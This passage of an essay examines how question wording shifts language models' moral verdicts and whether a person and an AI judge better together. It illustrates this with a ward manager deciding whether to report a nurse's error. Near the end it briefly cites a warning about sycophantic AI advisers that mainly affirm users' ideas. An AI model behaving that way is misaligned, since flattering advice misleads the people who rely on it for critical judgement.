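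Elkins and Chun converted every answer into a vote for or against the action, so disagreeing with "they should not rob the store" counted as favouring the robbery. Their index is the highest share of votes for the action under any of the four phrasings minus the lowest. It is 0 for a model that never changes and 1 for a model that reverses completely. The mean was 0.52. Small open models averaged 0.81, while US commercial models and Chinese commercial models each averaged 0.36. GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, GPT-5.2 scored 0.41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00.

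Noise inflates this index because the gap between the highest and lowest of several estimates is never negative. With 30 answers per phrasing, a model that favoured the action exactly half the time under every phrasing would still score about 0.19 on average, just inside the range below 0.2 that Elkins and Chun call robust. But noise cannot explain an average of 0.52. Elkins and Chun also repeated part of the test with the randomness in the models' word choice set to zero, and the index did not fall (it was 0.80, compared with 0.67 before).

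A more serious problem is that the phrasings are not logically equivalent. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can consistently disagree with both "he should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun's method counts this as a reversal. They acknowledge that the phrasings may differ pragmatically, but the logical difference affects the pattern behind their most striking result. The small open models favoured the action 29% of the time when asked whether someone should do it and 80% when asked whether they should not, so they mostly disagreed with both. Elkins and Chun suspect that the models overlook the word "not". A general tendency to answer "disagree" would produce similar figures, and so would a belief that both options are permissible, though such a belief is unlikely in the smallest models. The figure of 0.52 is therefore better read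 as an upper estimate of inconsistency than as a direct measurement.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how a faulty test can create an apparent moral preference. They re-examined an earlier study that had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, offering two options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". The study's program had not balanced how often each option appeared as Case 1. Where age was at stake, sparing the old was labelled Case 1 6,385 times and sparing the young only 2,071 times. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, chose Case 1 more often than Case 2 and so seemed to value the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

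They then balanced the options and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models, varying the labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer under every version in 0% of cases, Mistral 7B in 0.01%, Llama 3 8B in 1.3% and Llama 3.1 70B in 12.6%. Requiring agreement across all 16 versions is a strict standard. For the largest model, each altered version changed about 21% of answers on average. If those changes had been spread randomly across cases, only about 3% of cases would have kept the same answer throughout, rather than 12.6%, so the changes were concentrated in particular cases.

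### Why close cases are less stable

Oh and Demberg's results indicate that the models' answers became unstable when nothing in the case clearly favoured one side. When the two options changed places, Llama 3.1 70B answered inconsistently in 4% of dilemmas where the options differed only in whether people or pets would be spared, but in 76% of those where they differed only in whether men or women would be spared. In a further test where one option killed people and the other spared them, the models chose accurately across versions of the prompt, so they could follow the instructions.

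Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern in models' verdicts on everyday quarrels. Rewriting the posts flipped 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party and 54.0% of verdicts that blamed nobody. To test whether a model's indecision predicts these flips, they measured how much its verdicts on each post varied over 14 runs and counted flips against a separate fifteenth run, so that one unusual answer could not affect both measures. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Rewriting was about twice as likely to flip a model's verdict on posts where its verdicts varied widely as on posts where they hardly varied.

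Huang's model of the process explains why this should happen even if wording pushes equally hard on every case. Huang first measured each model's stance *θ* on a dilemma without any yes/no question, by having it rate the acceptability of a course of action and of its alternative in 24 formats and taking the difference. A stance of 0 is a tie. The probabilities for a pair of opposite questions are then

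*p±* = *σ*((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*), with *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and *s* is how gradually its verdicts change from one side to the other. If *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, a model at a tie favours the action 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. With a firm stance of *θ* = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The shift is the same size in both cases, but it reverses the verdict only at the tie.

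A test made up of cases that are clear-cut for a model will therefore make it look robust. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a perfect score in Elkins and Chun's audit, and Huang also found that reversing the question had little overall effect on it. But only three of Huang's 18 dilemmas were near a tie for this model, and the equation suggests two large pulls in opposite directions, one towards "no" and one towards the first option. The test was harder for GPT-5.4-mini, which was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas. Yes/no questions still hardly shifted its judgements, although it had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when the labels were neutral.

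The ward manager's case is more like the close ones. People seldom ask for advice when they find the answer obvious, so average flip rates probably understate how often wording decides the advice they receive. Varied answers from a chatbot could show that a case is close, but a user who asks once sees only one answer, which may be stated confidently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models hedged less when explaining their verdicts on stories rewritten in the third person, which was also the rewording that changed the most verdicts.

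### Longer reasoning and newer models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on their sample of 1,200 posts. Changing how the models were asked flipped 19.4% of verdicts, slightly below the 22–28% for ordinary models under the formats that asked for a fixed verdict. Reasoning might help a model notice that two descriptions amount to the same thing, but the two groups contained different models, so the gap is weak evidence that it helped here.

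They also looked for signs of rechecking in 9,831 of the reasoning texts, such as a return to the stated facts or a serious look at another interpretation. The verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when the reasoning showed rechecking under all three ways of asking, and 76.2% of the time when it showed none, so visible deliberation is a poor guarantee of a stable verdict. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that hard cases cause both the rechecking and the instability. The figures therefore don't show that rechecking makes judgement worse.

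Reasoning looks better in comparisons within one model family. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.23, which improved on 0.48 for the version without reasoning. Other families improved less, however, and the two versions may differ in more than reasoning. Huang varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. When models reasoned at length, the effect of reversing a question shrank by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. In GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Asking for a little reasoning often changed nothing because the model did none. On a low setting, Sonnet 4.6 skipped reasoning in 96.5% of its replies.

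These results support the second premise for the models tested, though less strongly than the largest percentages suggest. The form of a question can change a model's moral verdict more than chance would explain, mostly in close cases, and the size of the effect varies widely between models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes whether models are more sensitive than people as unsettled.

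The evidence on the newest models is narrower. Of these researchers, only Huang tested models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. With maximum reasoning, Opus 5 showed small effects on every measure, but its verdicts were so decisive that few dilemmas could have exposed a weakness, and Huang considers its susceptibility unresolved. Huang also used familiar stories with fixed texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results on retold stories come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is still unclear whether a 2026 model would give the ward manager the same advice if a colleague described the error instead.

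## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Two fallible judges can still do well together if each catches some of the other's mistakes. Most research on whether people and AI systems do this uses tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading a scan or spotting a fake review, so that researchers can score the person, the AI and the pair against the truth. Moral questions rarely have such an answer, but the scored tasks show how a pair can do better than either member alone and how often it does.

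### Two standards of success

*Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone, whereas complementarity requires it to beat both of its members. If *H*, *A* and *J* are the shares of correct answers given by the person, the AI and the pair, then

augmentation: *J* > *H*

complementarity: *J* > the larger of *H* and *A*.

A pair that does better than either member alone (complementarity) also does better than the person alone (augmentation), but the reverse is not always true. Someone who copies every answer from a more accurate AI does better than they would alone, but the pair is only as accurate as the AI.

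*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that produced both outcomes. Each task used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

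In the hotel review task, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but leaving the task to the AI would have raised accuracy by 18. In the bird task, people and the AI together were nine points more accurate than the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, as a sensible goal when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI. Otherwise, people could use whichever party is better, so the relevant standard is whether the pair does better than both. The two standards coincide when the person is more accurate than the AI, because a pair that does better than the person then also does better than the AI.

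### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well the person, the AI and the pair performed. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

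Human-AI pairs beat both the person and the AI working alone when people were the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

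The reversal arises partly because the combination is compared with whichever party does better alone. Where people were stronger, that comparison is with people alone, so the figure of 0.46 measures augmentation as well as complementarity. Where the AI was stronger, people gained more from its help (*g* = 0.74 over people alone), but the combination had to beat the AI. Skill in judging advice must still have played some part, because people who followed a weaker AI at random would have done worse than they did alone.

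The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better party alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). The estimate for creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not clearly different from zero.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of these experiments predate the leading language models, many used simple classifiers, and the results varied widely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), with almost no overlap in the studies covered. Their October 2026 results draw on 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

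| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Pair against the better party | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. The gain over people alone was again large when the AI was stronger. It was not large when the person was stronger, so the newer studies show less evidence of the complementarity that the earlier analysis found in that situation. Pairs also tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call this comparison exploratory.

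The newer figures need some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Few experiments measured the AI alone, so only 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, can show whether the pair outperformed both the person and the AI. Organisations may also lack this comparison. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says they tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of the person, the AI and the pair.

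Medical research shows much the same gap between augmentation and complementarity. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity was rarer than expected. In the randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a customised chatbot scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on diagnosis than those who used conventional resources, but that comparison establishes only augmentation.

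AI assistance can fail to improve people's judgement even when the AI is accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its assistance did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight.

### Counting corrections and mistakes

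In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) trace a pair's gains and losses to individual decisions. In their framework, a person answers a yes/no question alone, sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. They counted these patterns in seven clinical studies, two of which appear in the table. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, and in the other, endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips.

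| Person | AI | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer dropped | 11 | 173 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared wrong answer kept | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared wrong answer dropped | 1 | 245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct veto of the AI | 202 | 954 |
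| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong veto of the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch to the AI | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch to the AI | 21 | 540 |

*Human correction* holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the person against the AI. In the table, this means correct vetoes outnumber wrong ones. *Algorithmic correction* holds if the person is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, so correct switches outnumber wrong ones.

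Suppose first that the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI share. The pair's answers then differ from the AI's only where the person vetoes the AI, and they differ from the person's only where the person switches. It follows that

pair's right answers − AI's right answers = correct vetoes − wrong vetoes

pair's right answers − person's right answers = correct switches − wrong switches.

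Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, so under this assumption it holds exactly when both corrections hold. If one party is known to be stronger, one condition is enough. For example, if the AI is stronger, a pair that beats it must also beat the person, so only human correction needs checking.

The clinicians in both studies sometimes dropped shared answers, so the assumption does not strictly hold for them. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version that holds for any pair. It adds *d* to the right-hand side of each equation, where *d* is the number of shared wrong answers dropped minus the number of shared right answers dropped. Complementarity holds exactly when both resulting totals are positive.

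For the knee scans, *d* = 1 − 11 = −10. The pair gave 46 fewer right answers than the AI (202 − 238 − 10 = −46) and 15 more than the radiologists alone (46 − 21 − 10 = 15). Over 1,548 decisions, the advice raised the radiologists' accuracy slightly, from 76% to 77%, but the AI alone reached 80%. Most of the pair's shortfall against the AI came from wrong vetoes.

For the colorectal clips, *d* = 245 − 173 = 72. Over 10,580 decisions, the pair got 775 more right than the AI (954 − 251 + 72) and 359 more than the endoscopists alone (827 − 540 + 72). The pair was 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the endoscopists and 73% for the AI. Both gains would have remained without the dropped answers, so the corrections were enough to produce complementarity.

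The endoscopists were also much better at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, compared with 36% when they were right and the AI was wrong. Whether the AI was right made little difference to the radiologists, who switched 16% and 9% of the time, respectively, and kept their own answer in 87% of all disagreements.

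Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was stronger than the clinicians and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can weaken people's efforts to correct it. But by their counts, the clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, which suggests instead that they overruled the AI too often. Encouraging them to challenge it more could have made the results worse unless they also became better at choosing when to do so.

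A person and an AI can do better together than either alone even when the person rejects much of the AI's good advice. In a study of endoscopy for ulcerative colitis, clinicians who were initially wrong rejected correct advice from the AI 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The pair still did better than either alone because the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI and correctly overruled it 494 times.

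Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes comparing the pair with the better of the two answers in each case, a stricter standard than beating the party that is better on average. A pair that only chooses between the two answers cannot beat this benchmark, so it is hard to use as a pass mark for yes/no questions, but it does show how much a pair could gain. Someone who always chose the better answer would have been right on 95% of the knee decisions and 87% of the colorectal ones. The radiologists therefore had more to gain from combining answers than the endoscopists did, but they gained less.

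These studies provide limited evidence about AI systems in use. Five of the seven, including the one on knee scans, used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a working system, though the colorectal study used a real tool. In all seven, clinicians judged each case once before making their final decision, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The endoscopists could not have reached the 245 right answers in the "shared wrong answer dropped" row by following the AI, because it was wrong in those cases.

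### What a rule can guarantee in advance

Counting corrections can explain a pair's success only after someone has checked the answers. A hospital that wants to combine its doctors' judgements with an AI's would prefer a rule it could trust beforehand. Mathematical work on such rules shows what information they require.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, imagine a doctor and an AI grading the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the AI by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common kinds, and each party may be better at one of them. For each kind, let *h* be the doctor's average error, *a* the AI's, and *w* the weight, from 0 to 1, that the final decision gives to the doctor. The pair's error is then

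*w* · *h* + (1 − *w*) · *a*.

This assumes that, for each kind of patient, the pair performs as well as one of its members or somewhere between the two. Donahue and colleagues work through three cases.

| Case | Kind 1: *h*, *a* | Kind 1: *w* | Kind 2: *h*, *a* | Kind 2: *w* | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the worse party | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
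| More weight on the better party | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same weights, with wider gaps in skill | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The pair does worse than the doctor alone when the weight is in the wrong places. Moving the weight to the better party makes the pair better than the doctor alone (augmentation), though it still falls just short of the AI's 0.5. With the same weights, the pair does better than either alone (complementarity) once the doctor and the AI differ more in what they are good at.

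Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible in this model if each party's weight is the same for every kind of case, because the pair's average error must lie between its members' average errors. A rule that sets the weights from the two parties' overall accuracy alone therefore can't achieve complementarity. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, because the other party then can't improve the result on any of them.

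They also give an exact condition for the situation in which the AI has the lower average error. Writing averages over all cases with a bar, complementarity holds if and only if

Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*) > (*h̄* − *ā*) · *w̄*.

The left side is the covariance between the doctor's weight and the AI's disadvantage, which is large when the doctor gets more weight in the cases where the AI does worse. The right side is the AI's average lead multiplied by the doctor's average weight, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in all three cases. The left side is 0.100 in the middle row of the table, just too small, and 0.175 in the bottom row, which is large enough. A larger lead for the AI raises the right side, so the doctor's weight must be more concentrated in the cases where the AI does worse. This helps explain why pairs in the experiments so often fell short when the AI was stronger.

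The doctor and the AI may find the same patients difficult and still satisfy the condition, as long as the gap between them varies enough. However, a complementary pair cannot improve on the doctor's work for every kind of patient. That would require the AI to be better than the doctor on every kind, which would make complementarity impossible. In the bottom row, the overall average improves, but the average error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair.

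*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that following whichever party is more certain about a case does not guarantee better judgements than either would make alone, even if both are perfectly *calibrated*. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives many patients a 70% chance of being ill, 70% of them are.

The following example uses the construction in their proof, with invented figures. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill, and each diagnoses illness when the estimate is above 50%.

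| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 healthy | 40% | 70% |
| 2 ill | 40% | 100% |
| 7 ill | 100% | 70% |
| 3 healthy | 70% | 40% |
| 2 ill | 100% | 40% |
| 7 ill | 70% | 100% |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of illness, and two of them are ill. Each party alone makes five mistakes in 24 cases. But if the pair always follows the more confident party, it makes six, because it diagnoses illness in all six healthy patients. It does so because 70% is further from 50% than 40% is. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

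Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning a person's and an AI's calibrated estimates into yes/no decisions will sometimes be less accurate than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Campagner and colleagues describe this result as a limit on rules that use only overall accuracy, but it also covers rules that use the person's and the AI's estimates for each case.

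The theorem has one exception, which is when a party is completely certain. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, so that judge can safely overrule the other party. In the example, a pair that follows the doctor except when the AI is certain makes only three mistakes. This suggests a division of labour in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the estimate may be far less accurate in the cases where the other party disagrees.

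Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, as the colorectal endoscopists showed, but it requires more than two well-calibrated opinions. Peng and colleagues identify two things that have made combinations work elsewhere. One is that the judges' errors are independent, which we can't assume of a person and an AI. The other is knowledge of how the two behave together, including who tends to be right when they disagree. A designer can use past cases with known outcomes to build this knowledge into a rule, and a person can gain it through experience.

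Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that gave participants a chance to learn from the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, pairs scored *g* = 0.12 with this feedback and *g* = −0.17 without it. The difference is suggestive, but its 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69, and no experiment had varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may have produced it.

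Feedback may also determine whether an AI's explanations are useful. The 2024 meta-analysis found no clear benefit from explanations overall. Berger and colleagues found that pairs given explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). Pairs given both tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although this estimate came from only 24 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. An explanation can make bad advice as persuasive as good advice, but people who see the outcomes can learn to tell the two apart. The ward manager would find that harder, because she won't see any later result that shows whether she was right to report the nurse.

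## Whether complementarity applies to ethical questions

Measuring complementarity means comparing how often the person, the AI and the pair answer correctly, so it requires an answer key. Parts of the ward manager's question have correct answers, such as whether her hospital requires a report of every medication error and whether the wrong dose could have harmed a frailer patient. She and a chatbot can complement each other on these points in the ordinary sense. But once the facts are settled, she may still have to weigh openness about mistakes against fairness to a nurse who did no harm, and there is no agreed answer key for that.

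In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that researchers expect too much of complementarity, even where an answer key exists. Researchers can calculate it only for past cases, and two poor judges can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a record of complementarity as evidence that a way of working together is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results for a particular task. On their account, a patient or regulator is justified in accepting a result if a reliable process produced it.

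On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No pair can beat an AI that never errs, yet someone who always defers to such an AI follows a reliable process. Conversely, Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student, Jack, who catches many of a mediocre chatbot's mistakes while it catches some of his. Together they do better than either would alone, but their process is still not very reliable, because nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics and no institution oversees its use. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also look for evidence that the method meets the standards of its field and that institutions train users, monitor results and correct faults.

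Their account covers predictions, which someone can eventually compare with the truth. If we extend it to ethics, the two further kinds of evidence apply better than the record of accuracy. A hospital can check whether the manager heard the nurse's side and whether anyone reviews such decisions. It could also record how she and the chatbot do on ethical questions with an uncontroversial answer, such as whether to falsify a patient's chart. But wording seldom changes verdicts on clear cases, so a good record on them would be little evidence of how well she and the chatbot judge the close cases on which people want advice.

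### Four substitutes for an answer key

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Its counts show which standards researchers use. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Standard | What researchers measured | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a panel or majority | Match with a reference, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts | 52 (75%) |
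| Consistency | Whether verdicts stay the same across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 (41%) |
| Quality of the reasons | How good the justification for a verdict is | 27 (39%) |
| Endorsement on reflection | The nearest measure is whether a model can adjust to different moral outlooks | 13 (19%) |

Agreement with a panel is the most popular standard, but it is only as good as the panel. Suppose the staff on the manager's ward have long covered for one another. A panel of them would advise silence even about a mistake that could kill the next patient, and a judge who gave the same advice would get a perfect score. A majority's answer can also depend on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, a majority vote would make opposite answers correct under the two descriptions.

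Snoswell and colleagues add that different ways of combining people's judgements give different results, and that the combined judgement can be inconsistent even if each person's judgements are consistent. Suppose three colleagues agree that the manager should report the error if and only if it could happen again and a report would help to prevent that.

| | It could happen again | A report would help | She should report it |
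|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second colleague | Yes | No | No |
| Third colleague | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A researcher would mark "report" as wrong if they counted votes on the conclusion, but right if they counted votes on the conditions.

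We can measure consistency across frames without a panel. We can also define a version of complementarity for it, in which the pair's flip rate is lower than both the person's and the AI's. But a pair could meet this standard by caring only about the hospital's reputation and recommending silence however the error was described.

Good reasons seem a better sign of good judgement, but researchers struggle to measure their quality. Almost all the papers that tried relied on human raters, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked 586 people to compare pairs of answers to moral questions. On average, 73% of the raters for each pair chose the more popular answer, which is not far above the 64% or so expected from eight raters choosing at random.

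A bad judgement can also come with reasons that are sound but incomplete. A chatbot might argue for silence because the patient is well, the nurse is conscientious and fear of punishment discourages people from admitting mistakes. These reasons could all be true and clearly put, and silence could still be wrong because two drugs with similar labels share a shelf and someone will confuse them again. People may not notice what is missing. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people worked through moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

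The fourth standard is what the person would endorse on reflection. Philosophers often describe the goal of reflection as *reflective equilibrium*, the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But a manager who sincerely ranks loyalty to her staff above the safety of patients could reach this state and fully endorse a cover-up. It is also hard to know what someone would endorse on reflection, and reflecting on a case did not protect the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested from framing effects.

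Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a judge is reasonable instead of searching for correct answers. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. The test would catch most of the bad judgements above. For example, the judge who cares only about reputation is consistent, but its verdicts fall outside any acceptable range. But setting that range is itself a moral judgement, so the test works best for ruling out terrible advice. It can't show which of two reasonable verdicts on the nurse is better, or whether a pair has improved on a person who was already reasonable.

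### With and without moral facts

How much these limits matter depends partly on whether there are moral facts. A moral realist believes that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the manager's question has a correct answer, even if the answer is that she may do either. A pair can then be more accurate than its members without anyone being able to prove it, and the four standards are imperfect evidence of accuracy. Agreement, for instance, is good evidence only if people reached their views independently.

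Even people who believe in moral expertise disagree about what it is. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, contrasts realists who think it is knowledge of moral theory with particularists, who think it is a virtuous person's ability to see what matters in a situation. The first view favours a well-read AI, and the second favours the manager who knows her ward. Richter also reports the reply that both extremes are caricatures, since applying a theory takes practical wisdom and criticising a principle takes theory.

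The philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that objective values exist, partly because moral codes vary so much between societies. He concluded that ordinary moral claims are false because they presuppose such values. If so, the person, the AI and the pair all score zero on moral questions, and complementarity never occurs. A follower of Mackie can still want the manager's decision to rest on true beliefs about the ward, to be consistent and to reflect what she cares about. The second and fourth standards are then goals in themselves rather than evidence of something further.

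A realist can say that the manager who endorses a cover-up after full reflection is mistaken about what is right. A follower of Mackie can oppose her and try to stop her, but cannot say that she has missed a moral fact. Neither has any reason to let her choice between "report her" and "stay silent" settle the matter. Robustness is therefore a sensible aim on both views, though it is not enough on either.

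### The argument from different strengths

People who expect a person and an AI to judge better together often argue that each seems to have what the other lacks. They credit the person with knowledge of the situation, moral feeling and accountability for the result, and the AI with breadth of knowledge, patience and freedom from self-interest.

Kilov and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the person's knowledge and the AI's breadth. The researchers asked six language models and members of the public what mattered morally in short stories, and raters compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used published stories that made the relevant features obvious. The second used new stories with irrelevant details mixed in and loaded language removed. The table shows the chance, calculated from the results, that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the human one for identifying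 what mattered.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Breadth seems to have helped the models only when someone had already picked out the relevant facts. But the effects are modest, and all six models are now dated. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human answers to each story, so the human answers were stronger than those a typical member of the public would give. The two experiments used different stories and human answers, which may account for part of the reversal. With those reservations, the results support the idea that people are good at noticing what matters in a messy situation.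 Raters did not prefer the answers of professional philosophers to those of the public, so this ability may not depend on training in ethics.

The manager's knowledge helps the pair only if she uses it or passes it on. She may know that the nurse was on her second shift in a row but not think to mention it. A good adviser would ask, but only three of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models recognise when they need more information.

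Moral feeling can alert people to a wrong that a rule permits. *Tools of war and virtue* retells an episode from *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was watching the Afghan border in 2004. A girl of five or six walked towards them with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. The laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Feeling can also mislead. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality, although what disgusts people need not be morally relevant. They conclude that intuitions and emotions are often useful but that we can't know when to trust them. A strong feeling therefore gives the manager a reason to look harder at her case, but it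 doesn't settle what she should conclude.

Accountability is a different kind of strength. Richter argues that people should not easily defer to AI systems on moral questions, because the systems cannot bear responsibility. Users seem to share some of this reluctance. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants wanted no AI adviser in 12% of choices when its role was to give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. Accountability is a reason for the manager to make the decision, but it is not evidence that she would make it well. If her superiors judge her by the number of errors on her ward, accountability gives her a motive to stay silent.

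A chatbot has no career on the ward and no friendship with the nurse, so it lacks the manager's particular interests, but it may serve other interests or have other biases. Its developer wants people to keep using it, and Richter warns of sycophantic systems that mainly affirm a user's ideas when critical judgement requires resistance. Some models' tendency to answer "no" does not come from self-interest, but it can distort advice just as much. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a related criticism, that the ideal of an impartial adviser wrongly assumes stable principles that apply everywhere, when people's values change with experience and culture.

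The AI's most plausible strength is patience. A chatbot can consider the same case under 20 descriptions without tiring, and in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers, which the manager cannot do. But it will usually consider only the description she gives it.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would also require a procedure that uses the different strengths of the human and the AI. Donahue and colleagues' doctor and AI had different strengths, but together they did worse than either alone when the worse party for each kind of patient got more weight.

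Such a procedure sets out who contributes what and whose view prevails on each kind of question. On checkable tasks, people can learn what works from their results, and researchers can test the procedure by counting right and wrong corrections. The manager gets no such feedback on the moral part of her question, so someone would have to design a procedure for her on other grounds.

### The artificial moral adviser

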